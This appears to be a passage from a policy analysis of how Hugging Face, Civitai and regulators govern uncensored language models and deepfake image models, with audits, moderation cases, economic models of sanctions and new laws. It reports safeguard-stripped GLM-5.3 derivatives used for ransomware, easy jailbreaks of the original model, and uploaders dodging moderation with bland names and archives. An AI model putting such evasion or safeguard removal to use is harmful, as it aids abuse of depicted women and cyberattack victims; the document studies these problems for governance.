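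The program is probably less accurate when uploaders conceal what they have done, because the researchers identified the known cases from descriptions and tags. But they also tested a sample of 106 models on 55 harmful prompts each. Models that the program had classed as uncensored answered 69% of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23% for the others. A host could use a program like this to decide which models to test first.

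Once someone has downloaded a model, the host can no longer see how it is used. Lin and colleagues found 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored text generation, but could identify the models behind only 65, partly by monitoring network traffic. One erotic role-play service had renamed its two open models "LLMv1" and "LLMv2". When people run a model on their own computers, there is no website to inspect.

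Spaces, the demos that people can run in a browser, normally run on Hugging Face's own servers. The company could screen every request and image there, so its rules should be easiest to enforce on Spaces.

### Reports, scans and labels

Hugging Face finds most harmful models through user reports. Someone has to come across a model and object to it, and people who went looking for it are unlikely to object.

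Malicious code gets more systematic treatment. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains that the security company Protect AI scans models for code that could damage a user's device, and that users can see the results before downloading. For models that generate abusive material, the guide directs people to a reporting link. This fits the earlier prediction that people who share models would act most readily on harms to themselves, since the scans protect downloaders automatically while the targets of deepfakes depend on someone complaining.

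Hugging Face also seems to scan the code of Spaces, judging by users who say it locked them out by mistake. In *Space flagged as abusive by mistake*, sunsc0rch suspects that a filter reacted to words such as "exploits" and "payloads" in descriptions of about 270 security tools. If so, the filter, like a keyword search, can flag a security researcher who describes their work openly and miss an attacker who calls a file "Test model".

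One of the mildest measures is the "Not For All Audiences" label, which shows visitors a warning they can dismiss with a click. Uploaders can add the label themselves. According to Hugging Face, other users can propose it, but it appears only if the uploader accepts. Staff sometimes propose it too, as no-mad did in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, although the content policy also allows them to impose it.

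Lin and colleagues found the label on 1,916 (16.52%) of the 11,598 models they classed as uncensored. They treat these as models that Hugging Face had flagged for breaking its policy, but uploaders may have added the label themselves. The figure therefore doesn't show how many models the company had reviewed. It could have reviewed far fewer, or it could have reviewed many others and decided they needed no label.

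The 11,598 models are also a mixed group. About three-quarters are compressed copies of other models in the group, so one unlabelled original can add many unlabelled copies to the count. Some had no safeguards to remove, including the original Mistral-7B, a base model with almost 20 million downloads. The list includes R1 1776, which Perplexity made to undo Chinese political censorship. The study shows that most models likely to answer harmful requests carry no warning of this kind, whoever was supposed to add it, but this doesn't mean that Hugging Face neglected 83% of a collection of dangerous models.

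### An audit of image-editing demos

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, tested Spaces in the summer of 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three exercises.

The first looked for safeguards in the demos' code. On 25 June the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the result before showing it to the user, mostly with a filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. None checked the user's prompt or the uploaded picture.

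The missing filters would matter little if the models themselves refused to make sexual images. To test this, the researchers gave the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and a one-line request to show her topless. They used no tricks to get around refusals. Seven of the nine complied.

For the third exercise, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for. Every user got an error message instead of an image, and the researchers stored no names, accounts or addresses. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

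Of these requests, 73% were sexual. The rest were mundane, such as removing a background or restoring an old photo. About 61% of all requests, or 83% of the sexual ones, were to undress or sexualise someone in the uploaded picture. Women made up 95% of the people in those pictures. The researchers judged that 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved someone recognisable, so a policy focused on celebrities would miss most victims.

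The audit is good evidence that popular demos lacked filters and that people used such demos to try to undress women. It is weaker evidence about how common this is:

- The 3% comes from an unstated number of Spaces, at most 1,400. It also depends on a language model reading the code correctly, and it covers only filters that the demo's author had added. A filter built into a model or an outside service wouldn't show up.
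- Nine models and one prompt can't give a reliable rate for image models in general.
- The 73% is a share of requests. The researchers couldn't count people because they deliberately kept no user data, so one persistent user could account for dozens.
- They couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. I doubt it is, because everyone who used the Spaces got an error. Someone who wanted a background removed could go to any of hundreds of working tools, but someone trying to undress a classmate might suspect a filter and reword the request several times, with each attempt counted as another request. The true share on working Spaces could be higher or lower.

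Even a much lower share would be a serious problem for the host. If 10% of requests were sexual and the other proportions stayed the same, one request in twelve would still be to undress or sexualise someone in a picture. Hugging Face could install one filter for all the Spaces that edit images, without having to guess uploaders' intentions or access anyone's private computer.

### From a polite request to a ban

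Hugging Face can apply graduated sanctions like those in Ostrom's communities. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* reproduces the content policy's list of penalties, which runs from asking the uploader for changes to closing the account. Gating access to a model is not on the list, but the company did this with GPT-4chan. The table lists the main measures in rough order of severity.

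| Measure | Effect on the uploader | Effect on someone who wants the file |
|---|---|---|
| Request for changes | Has to edit the page, the code or the name | None, unless the uploader complies |
| Audience label | Has a warning on the page | One extra click |
| Removal from rankings | Gets fewer casual visitors | Has to search or have a link |
| Gate | Loses users who won't accept the terms | Has to accept terms or wait for approval |
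| Removal of the file | Loses the page and its downloads | Has to find another copy |
| Closure of the account | Loses everything stored there | Has to find other copies of all the uploader's files |

The first step can work well. In *Illegal or restricted content*, no-mad flagged a Space after a private report about pictures in its public gallery, and asked the owner to add safeguards or remove the offending material. The owner deleted the whole gallery, and no-mad restored the Space. In another discussion with the same title, no-mad told an owner about several reports of users' uploads and warned that staff might act if nothing changed. Both owners ran services that other people had misused, and they had a working demo to lose and probably cared little about the offending pictures.

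A request can also fail to address the harm. In *Report*, no-mad told an uploader that a model's name broke the rules on hate speech and violence, and asked for a new one. A new name makes the site less offensive to browse but doesn't change what the model generates. If the model itself is harmful, a blander name also makes it harder for the next moderator to find.

Two harder cases involved people who uploaded harmful models on purpose. In July 2025, Transformer found dozens of adapters on Hugging Face with filenames that openly described pornographic images of female celebrities. One targeted a teenage-looking likeness of an actress and had been online for almost five months. The models were still up even though 404 Media had reported on the wider collection more than a week earlier. A Hugging Face spokesperson said its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to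 report anything they found.

Transformer then sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models it had reviewed. The company removed some of them, but several stayed up, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress had made at 15. A few accounts had uploaded much of the material, and Hugging Face had not banned any of the prolific uploaders whose accounts Transformer had reviewed. Another brief search turned up many more such models from the same people.

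Moderators didn't have to infer anyone's intentions in this case, because the filenames were explicit, the policy clearly applied, and a journalist had supplied a list. So the difficulty of detection can't explain why some models stayed online. The penalty also didn't increase for repeat violations. One user who had uploaded many forbidden files lost a few of them and kept the account.

In the second case, in October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. An account called Audnai had uploaded it. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that Audnai still had another GLM-5.3 derivative on the site, behind a gate and advertised as refusing only 7.5% of harmful requests. The account also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. The page for another uploader's GLM-5.3 derivative described it as built for offensive cybersecurity, and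 its makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types).

Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. There could be an innocent explanation, such as staff receiving a complaint about only one model or thinking a gate was enough for Audnai's second version. But uploaders could learn very little about the rule from these decisions, except perhaps that a provocative name makes removal more likely.

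The removal can't have made much difference to attackers either. Fasano and colleagues got past the original GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their tests with simple techniques. According to Stokel-Walker, the model complied with every harmful request in another set of tests once they had removed its safety restrictions. An attacker who lost access to Audnai's version could therefore use the original with slightly more effort, or download a competitor's. The best reasons for removing it are that the host should not advertise an attack tool and that other modifiers might notice the removal.

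Suppose an uploader gains g from publishing a forbidden model, the host catches it with probability p, and the uploader loses L if caught. A purely self-interested uploader is deterred only if pL exceeds g. When the only penalty is the removal of one file, L may be the few minutes it takes to upload it again under another name. Doubling the number of moderators might double p, but it achieves little if L stays close to zero. Closing a popular account makes L much larger, because the uploader loses followers, download counts and a name that people recognise.

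On this evidence, Hugging Face uses the lower steps sensibly with cooperative owners but is inconsistent about the higher ones. Two cases chosen by journalists can't show how it treats the average violation, because journalists have reason to write about failures and don't cover models that staff quietly remove on the first day.

### Appeals

Scans and reports will sometimes flag the wrong person, so people need a way to object. Hugging Face's users can appeal, but according to ConductAtlas, the policy sets no deadline for deciding complaints and no notice period before the company closes an account.

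Users describe the process differently. In the forum discussion *Unban me, please*, one person reports regaining an account after emailing the safety team. A filter that scans Spaces had apparently triggered the ban, and Hugging Face was investigating whether the filter had malfunctioned. Another user, Staticaliza, lost an account in mid-2025 over a Space's code. Support staff confirmed that the ban was intentional, but Staticaliza says they gave no reason. *Need Help* collects similar cases, including one where a staff member blamed an internal alert and the user later regained access.

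These posts come from people with a grievance, and the company's side is mostly missing. Still, Hugging Face banned someone over a Space's code in the same summer that it left prolific uploaders of celebrity deepfakes alone. This may be because an automated filter can recognise suspicious code and lock an account immediately, while nobody had built an equivalent for adapters. If so, users would face the heaviest penalties for the violations that are easiest to detect, whether or not those do the most harm.

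GitHub has a clearer procedure. Users fill out a form and normally have up to six months to appeal. GitHub distinguishes an appeal, which disputes the decision, from a request for reinstatement, in which the user fixes the problem and agrees to follow the rules in future. The second option suits graduated sanctions because a first offender can return without proving the moderators wrong. No-mad informally offered the gallery's owner much the same deal.

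An appeals system that only uploaders use will tend to correct wrongful removals but not wrongful decisions to do nothing. The target of a deepfake adapter may never learn that someone reported it and that staff left it up, whereas a banned hobbyist knows about the ban.

### Who pays to punish

Reporting a model takes time, and reviewing it takes more. If the report succeeds, everybody who dislikes such models benefits, including those who did nothing, so each person would rather leave the job to someone else. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Punishment might stop people from free-riding on a norm, but people can also free-ride by leaving the punishing to others.

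In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated 20 players who could each cheat. A cheat gained 3 points, and every other player lost 1. Anyone who saw the cheating could punish it, which took 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. Players differed in how boldly they cheated and how readily they punished, and the more successful ones had more offspring. Punishers deterred cheats but lost points by doing so, while players who never punished enjoyed the same protection. Over time, the willingness to punish tended to die out and cheating spread.

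Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who fail to punish. A player who saw someone ignore a cheat could take 9 points from that bystander, again by giving up 2 points. Punishing the cheat meant a certain loss of 2 points, while doing nothing risked a loss of 9, so a bystander was better off punishing if the chance of being caught doing nothing was above 2/9, or about 22%. The norm against cheating took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm.

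Metanorms can rescue a norm, but not reliably, even in a simulation designed around them. Axelrod found that the players had to be fairly willing to punish from the start. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005) and could get the opposite result by running it for longer or slightly changing the numbers.

Real people are more willing to punish than the simulated ones. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter gave students 20 units of money each and put them in groups of four. Each unit a student put into a common project returned 1.6 units, split equally among the four, so the contributor got back only 0.4. In some rounds, after seeing what everyone had given, students could pay one unit to take three from another member. The groups changed every round, so nobody could profit later from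 having punished a free-rider.

About 84% of the students punished someone at least once, and they mostly punished people who had given less than average. In the last round with punishment, more than three-quarters gave at least 15 of their 20 units. In the last round without punishment, about three-quarters gave 5 or fewer. The students also reported anger at free-riders, which may be why they paid to punish people they would never meet again.

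Fehr and Gächter's experiment differs from model sharing in two ways. Participants saw exactly what the others had contributed, whereas most misuse of models is invisible, and the free-riders had cheated the punishers themselves. *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004), by Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, comes closer because the punisher was an uninvolved observer, who watched one person decide how much money to share with another. When the first person shared less than half, about 60% of observers paid to punish them, though less severely than the victims of unfairness did. This is some reason to think that people who share models would act on behalf of strangers, provided they could see the harm.

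People might still hesitate to report a violation if the offender can retaliate. In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let subjects punish those who had punished them. This made subjects less willing to punish, so cooperation broke down. A public report on Hugging Face carries a similar risk because the uploader and their fans can see the reporter's username. Private reports would reduce this risk, but they would also hide the disapproval from everyone else.

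Hugging Face partly avoids the second-order problem by paying its moderators, as the irrigators of Castellón paid guards, so moderators don't need to feel angry on a stranger's behalf to act. But someone still has to notice when the moderators do nothing. The irrigators had a reason to check on their guards because they lost water when the guards failed to act. Hugging Face's community relies largely on outsiders, including journalists and auditors such as AI Forensics, for this checking and so for what Axelrod calls a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish violations.

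### What volunteer moderators achieve on Reddit

Communities can also try to prevent breaches so there is less to punish. The best evidence comes from Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers moderate most forums. J. Nathan Matias (2019) ran a field experiment with the moderators of its science forum, which had 13 million subscribers, and reported it in *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation through Social Norms in 2,190 Online Science Discussions*. A random selection of those discussions had a notice about the forum's rules at the top, and the rest had none.

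The notice raised the share of newcomers' comments that followed the rules by more than 8 percentage points. It also increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average, perhaps because people felt safer joining a discussion with visible standards. Because the notice was assigned to discussions at random, these differences are much better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons of Apache projects.

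But more participation can mean more work for moderators. Suppose that without the notice, newcomers write 100 comments and 40 break the rules. With it, they write 170 and 32% break the rules, or about 54. A smaller share of comments breaks the rules, but moderators have more to remove. With effects of this size, the notice reduces the number of violations only if fewer than about a fifth of newcomers' comments would break the rules without it.

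A host could easily repeat the experiment by showing half of all uploaders a short notice about labels, consent and safeguards before they publish, then comparing what the two groups upload. I expect the notice would affect people who don't know the rules or have never thought about them, such as a hobbyist who forgets to label an adult model. It would probably have less effect on people who name a deepfake adapter "Test model", since they presumably know the rules already.

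Matias's study also had a simple measure of compliance: whether the moderators let a comment stand. They could read a comment in seconds and see the entire offence. A volunteer reviewing a model would need suitable hardware, the right prompts and some idea of what to look for, and would probably still miss things. The volunteer would also get less out of the work. Reddit's moderators take part in the discussions they protect, while a volunteer who tests deepfake adapters looks at abusive images to protect strangers.

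Volunteers can't test whether a model generates sexual images of children, because the test itself may be a crime. That leaves testing by specialists with legal permission, or indirect methods such as examining the training data.

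## Pressure from payment companies, the press and the law

Journalists and auditors can embarrass a host that leaves harmful models up, but they can't order it to do anything. A payment company can cut off the host's income, and a government can fine it. Several hosts have changed their rules because of such threats, sometimes before anyone carried out the threat.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for self-regulation that works because a stronger power might step in if it fails. Fritz Scharpf used the phrase in *Games Real Actors Play* (1997) for negotiations in which everyone knows that the government could impose a solution. For example, an industry might agree to stop using a dangerous chemical because it expects a harsher law if it doesn't.

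Suppose a safety rule costs a host c, and a stronger power's intervention would cost it L. The chance of intervention is q₀ if the host does nothing and q₁ if it adopts the rule. A host that cares only about money will adopt the rule when (q₀ − q₁)L is greater than c. If L is 100 and the rule cuts the chance from 50% to 10%, the host will accept a rule that costs up to 40. The threat doesn't work if nobody outside notices the harm, because q₀ is then close to zero. It also doesn't work if the stronger power will intervene whatever the host does, because q₀ and q₁ are then equal.

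Ostrom's seventh principle, that governments should leave communities free to make their own rules, seems to conflict with relying on outside threats. She reasoned that if officials think only they can make rules, a fisherman who dislikes a local limit can get them to overturn it. The two ideas are compatible as long as the outside power only threatens to intervene, because the community still writes the rules. They conflict when the community's rules are poor and people outside it bear the harm, as with sexual deepfakes, because the victims may have only an outside power to turn to.

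### What Civitai allowed

Civitai launched in November 2022 and had about 3 million registered users two years later. It banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages but allowed models that could make them, as long as the sample images were not sexual.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux, a new open image model, came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Some targets were little known, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making an adapter could take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a computer with a powerful graphics card.

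Not all of these models were for pornography. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". These tags probably understate sexual use, because an uploader who advertised it risked having the model removed. The researchers did not generate any images to test what the models could do.

Civitai enforced another rule, its ban on realistic depictions of children, much better. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them, and the company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse material. So Civitai could keep out a type of model when it was determined to. But the law punishes child abuse material severely and nearly everyone condemns it, so this contrast can't show whether legal risk or shared disgust led to the better enforcement.

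From October 2023, users could also post "bounties", which were requests for a model or picture in return for Buzz, Civitai's virtual currency. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted up to January 2025. They identified 323 that asked for depictions of real people, 289 of which were for depictions of women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual or graphic, but this is probably an undercount, because the language model that helped sort the bounties refused to process the most explicit images and the researchers gave it only the titles and descriptions of those requests.

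The average bounty was about $6, and tips for all the celebrity models together came to roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model. Creators had other ways to earn Buzz, but most people who made these models can't have been doing it for the money, so cutting off their earnings would have been a weak deterrent.

There are also signs of a norm among users. When one person requested a deepfake and posted pictures of a woman, others publicly questioned whether the request was ethical. The requester replied that she was their wife. Nobody could verify the claim, and Civitai gave her no way to confirm that she had agreed.

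In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues report that some were still on the site when they wrote their paper. Civitai also had a notice for such requests, which limited them to non-sexual images and explained how the person depicted could ask for removal. The notice was missing from 10 of the 24 explicit requests.

### From press reports to an ultimatum

The technology news site 404 Media began reporting on Civitai in 2023. Soon after bounties began, its article *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described a request for a model of a person with no significant public presence online. That December, Civitai's image generator began to block prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, this followed another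 404 Media investigation, and the generator still made sexual images of other celebrities. OctoML, which supplied Civitai with computing power, stopped working with Civitai.

Press coverage led Civitai to add a filter, but uploads of AI models of celebrities kept growing for at least another year. Payment companies had a much larger effect. According to Civitai (2025), its payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments.

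Civitai tried to compromise in April by banning depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It also stopped creators from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. The card processor left anyway on 22 May. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) said the changes had "opened some doors" but the site was still outside the processors' "comfort zone".

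That same day, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, even if the content was harmless. The ban covered fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described the ban as a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment companies and said Civitai had to complete it that week.

Civitai also cited the EU AI Act and the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed three days earlier. The laws probably mattered less than the payment companies, since neither law required a site to remove an innocent picture of an actor, and US hosts had another year before they had to take down sexual images on request. However, the payment companies may have been worried about the new laws, and only Civitai's side of the negotiations is public.

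The payment processors' January demand was already more than a background threat. They wanted Civitai to remove all sexual content, so better rules on consent would not have satisfied them, and the April compromise did not. In the terms used above, q₀ and q₁ were nearly equal. The May ban was a better option for Civitai because it preserved the chance of accepting card payments again.

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would make sexual deepfakes significantly harder to create, at least temporarily. Users later copied thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face.

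### Tensor.Art and Civitai's two sites

Then, in July 2025, Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, "temporarily" restricted models, tools and posts related to pornography or real celebrities. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art also blamed payment processors.

Losing card payments hurt Civitai badly. The number of Buzz buyers fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. In October the company turned Civitai Green, which had been a filtered view of its main site, into a separate site without sexual content that took card payments through Stripe. Civitai later wrote that its moderation had become "a competitive advantage", because partners could see how much control it had over what users posted. This is how the shadow of hierarchy should work, with the host gaining something it wants by enforcing its rules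 better.

Civitai has since separated the two parts of its business further. In April 2026 it moved its full catalogue and its mature content to civitai.red, which takes only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026). Sogni is a competitor, but Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) also describes two sites. Since November, creators have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover on each site. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content, but the files are the same on both sites, so the check affects what visitors see but doesn't change what the model can do.

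Payment companies therefore stopped explicit content from being sold by card but did not end the trade in it. A site that no longer depends on cards also has less to lose from the next ultimatum, so L is smaller. Civitai wants to go further and let people run their own connected versions of the site, beyond the reach of "a payment processor, a government, or any other gatekeeper".

### What the law requires of hosts

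The Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The ban took effect when the president signed the law on 19 May 2025. *Reminder*, from the Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, notes that the duties for websites began a year later.

Those duties apply to public sites with a forum for user-generated content, which seem to include Hugging Face and Civitai. Proskauer's *Take It Down Act Signed into Law* explains that a site must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. Sites that remove a lawful image in good faith are not liable for the mistake, so a cautious host tends to remove too much.

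The Act covers images, so it applies to a sexual sample picture on a model's page but probably not to the adapter used to make it, because a file of weights doesn't depict anyone. Civitai's ban is much broader than the Act.

The EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, as well as systems that make child abuse material. The ban was part of a package of amendments to the AI Act published in July 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, 2026) and has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

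The ban covers only some of the image models that someone could misuse. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that it applies to a provider only if such images are the system's purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result. Providers can also comply by adding adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

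The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from its bans. Those bans seem clearly to cover an image-editing demo that undresses women on request, as most of the demos AI Forensics tested did. An adapter is harder to classify because it does nothing by itself and so may not count as a "system". It is also unclear when a host becomes responsible for a tool that a user uploaded.

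The European Parliament's *AI Act* extends the ban to "deployers", meaning those who use the systems for this purpose, but exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. A teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photo at home would therefore fall under national criminal law instead. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), and the guidelines may settle some of the doubts.

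In July 2026 Sarah El Haïry, the French high commissioner for children, learned of the AI Forensics findings and referred Hugging Face to three authorities: the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service that handles reports of illegal content online (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). A referral is only a request to investigate, but it shows how outside auditors can bring a host to the attention of someone with legal power. California's AB 621, passed in 2025, lets victims sue companies that knowingly help others distribute sexual deepfakes. This gives suppliers a reason to drop sites that host them, although the payment processors had already dropped Civitai when the law passed.

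### What the law requires of developers

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of this paperwork unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents, even if it gives the weights away.

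These duties rarely apply to people who modify a model. Under guidelines from July 2025, someone who alters a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 takes far too little computation, by Vonk's estimate, to reach that threshold. EU law therefore supports the norm of assessing risks before release but does very little to support keeping safeguards in derivatives.

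Providers must also mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can recognise them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that providers of systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The requirement is easier to enforce on a website than on downloaded weights, since a user who controls the software can often switch the marking off.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Few open-weight models are known to have been trained with that much computation, and hobbyists who modify them are well below the revenue limit.

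### Which changes came from within

The table lists the main rule changes at three hosts and what is known to have caused them.

| Date | Change | Documented trigger |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Hugging Face gates GPT-4chan, then blocks it | Criticism from researchers and users |
| June 2023 | Hugging Face adopts a content policy based on consent | None from outside; staff drafted it |
| December 2023 | Civitai's generator blocks some sexual prompts about celebrities | A 404 Media investigation |
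| August 2024 | Civitai bans bounties for real people | None documented |
| April 2025 | Civitai bans several sexual themes and ends earnings from content depicting real people | Payment processors |
| May 2025 | Civitai bans all depictions of real people | Possible payment partners; Civitai also cited new laws |
| July 2025 | Tensor.Art restricts pornography and celebrity models | Payment processors |
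| July 2025 | Civitai withdraws Stability AI's main models from its generator | Stability AI's new ban on explicit content |
| October 2025 | Civitai stops users from spending free Buzz on sexual images | Card processor's requirements; Civitai also cited safety |
| October 2026 | Civitai refuses uploads that copy another creator's model | None documented |

Other companies or journalists prompted six of the ten changes. Three have no documented outside trigger but may have had one. Civitai's ban on bounties for real people, for instance, came after months of unfavourable press.

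The GPT-4chan case is the best example of a community enforcing a norm, because the researchers and users who objected had no power over Hugging Face's income or legal position. Civitai's rule against copied models is the clearest case of a host protecting its own members. Its bounty ban, which protected outsiders, was poorly enforced until payment companies forced Civitai to adopt a wider ban.

Stability AI's acceptable use policy is a rare example of a use restriction that changed what a host did. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Civitai had to withdraw the main models from its generator to comply. The restriction worked against a company that openly offered the models as a service, but not against people running downloaded copies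 in private.

### Whose preferences count?

A common objection to outside pressure is that it enforces whatever the powerful party wants. The safety norm here is about consent, but Civitai's payment processors objected to AI-generated sexual content. If Civitai had obeyed them in January 2025, it would have removed drawings of imaginary adults as well as deepfakes. Much of what it banned in April was legal and depicted no real person. The May ban also removed models people made of themselves. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent so that some of these could return.

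404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how payment companies also put pressure on Itch.io, a shop for independent games, and argues that these companies are changing what people can easily find online. But 404 Media accepts that some of their earlier targets, such as the Civitai models used for sexual deepfakes, were doing real harm.

The objection doesn't show that Civitai should have been left alone. For two and a half years, its rules favoured the people who made and downloaded models of real people over the people depicted. Payment companies ended this within months, a year before US law gave victims a right to have images removed within 48 hours.

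The Civitai case shows that the source of the pressure matters. Pressure from payment companies is quicker than legislation but much less accountable. A legislature has to publish its laws, voters can replace it, and courts can strike down a ban that goes too far. A payment company can set its terms in private, and Civitai's users learned of them only from Civitai. Neither the users nor the women depicted, who might have wanted the ban two years earlier, could appeal to the processor.

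Hugging Face's removal of models that imitated Xi Jinping singing raises the same concern about political speech. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder removed one of the models, citing the licence clause and the company's own rule against impersonating people without consent. Yet Hugging Face still hosted models that did essentially the same with President Biden's voice. The report came weeks after the company confirmed that China was blocking its site.

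The company attributed one removal to a rightsholder's request, so a simpler explanation than special treatment for the Chinese president is that somebody complained about the Xi models and nobody complained about the Biden ones. Still, a company hoping to return to China would have a motive for special treatment. A host that enforces its rules mainly when someone complains will tend to protect people with lawyers or officials watching out for them, which most targets of sexual deepfakes don't have.

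## What happens to models after a host removes them

When a host deletes a model, anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. This movement of banned material, or of the people who want it, to another site is called displacement. If displacement were always complete, Civitai's ban on models of real people, which it adopted under pressure from payment companies, would only have moved those models to other sites.

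To judge a removal, we need to know whether the file survives, whether ordinary users can still find it, and whether total use of such models falls. An adapter can survive on a stranger's hard drive, where most people who want it will never find it. Even if every copy disappears, someone who wanted the adapter may train a new one or switch to another tool, so total use may not fall.

### Civitai's deleted models

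Civitai announced its ban in May 2025 and gave uploaders a short time before it deleted their models. Other users copied the models during that time. 404 Media reports that they organised the work on the chat service Discord, where some shared a program for uploading models to Hugging Face in batches. By July more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face. According to Transformer, a few accounts had uploaded much of the collection.

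Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the known copies were roughly a tenth of the total. The others may survive on private computers or other sites, and volunteers were still finding and uploading more in July. But some became hard to get. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan threads about making sexual images of real people. In July 2025, one user complained that they couldn't find adapters for two particular celebrities, and that people had been making new ones privately since Civitai's ban.

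The copies on Hugging Face were also harder to find than the originals. Their generic names hid them from moderators and from ordinary users who didn't know about the archivists' separate index.

Archiving has since become more organised. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) looked for image models whose makers advertised uses that hosts restrict, from pornography to copying cartoon characters. They found 23,947 entries on eight sites. One site, an archive with no published content policy, had 8,318 entries, all for models from other hosts. Of these, 997 (12%) had first appeared on Civitai and were no longer available there, but people could still get them through the archive.

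Wang and colleagues report that 41% of all entries were copies from another site. Most of these were on the archive, where every entry is a copy. On the other seven sites, about 9% of entries (1,442 of 15,629) were labelled as copies.

The archive grew suddenly on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content. Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration of models, but the models' makers don't seem to have left Civitai, where they added 451 models of this kind in April and 446 in May. More likely, archivists copied existing models because they expected deletions, while makers stayed where the audience was.

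Active members of deepfake forums can evidently still get banned models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports on links that users of a 4chan board shared over 41 days in early 2026. The links led to 1,451 models whose publishers described them as sexually explicit, and 98.7% of these came through a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models on that archive at least once. However, the researchers counted only working links, so they could not tell how many banned models had vanished. Some people also pass copies directly between their own computers, so no host can remove them.

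It is much less clear whether Civitai's ban has led people to make fewer sexual deepfakes. Medeiros and colleagues found a brief rise in mentions of models, adapters and similar resources in July and August 2025, and suggest "possible displacement" from Civitai. But their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't compare these mentions with the level before it.

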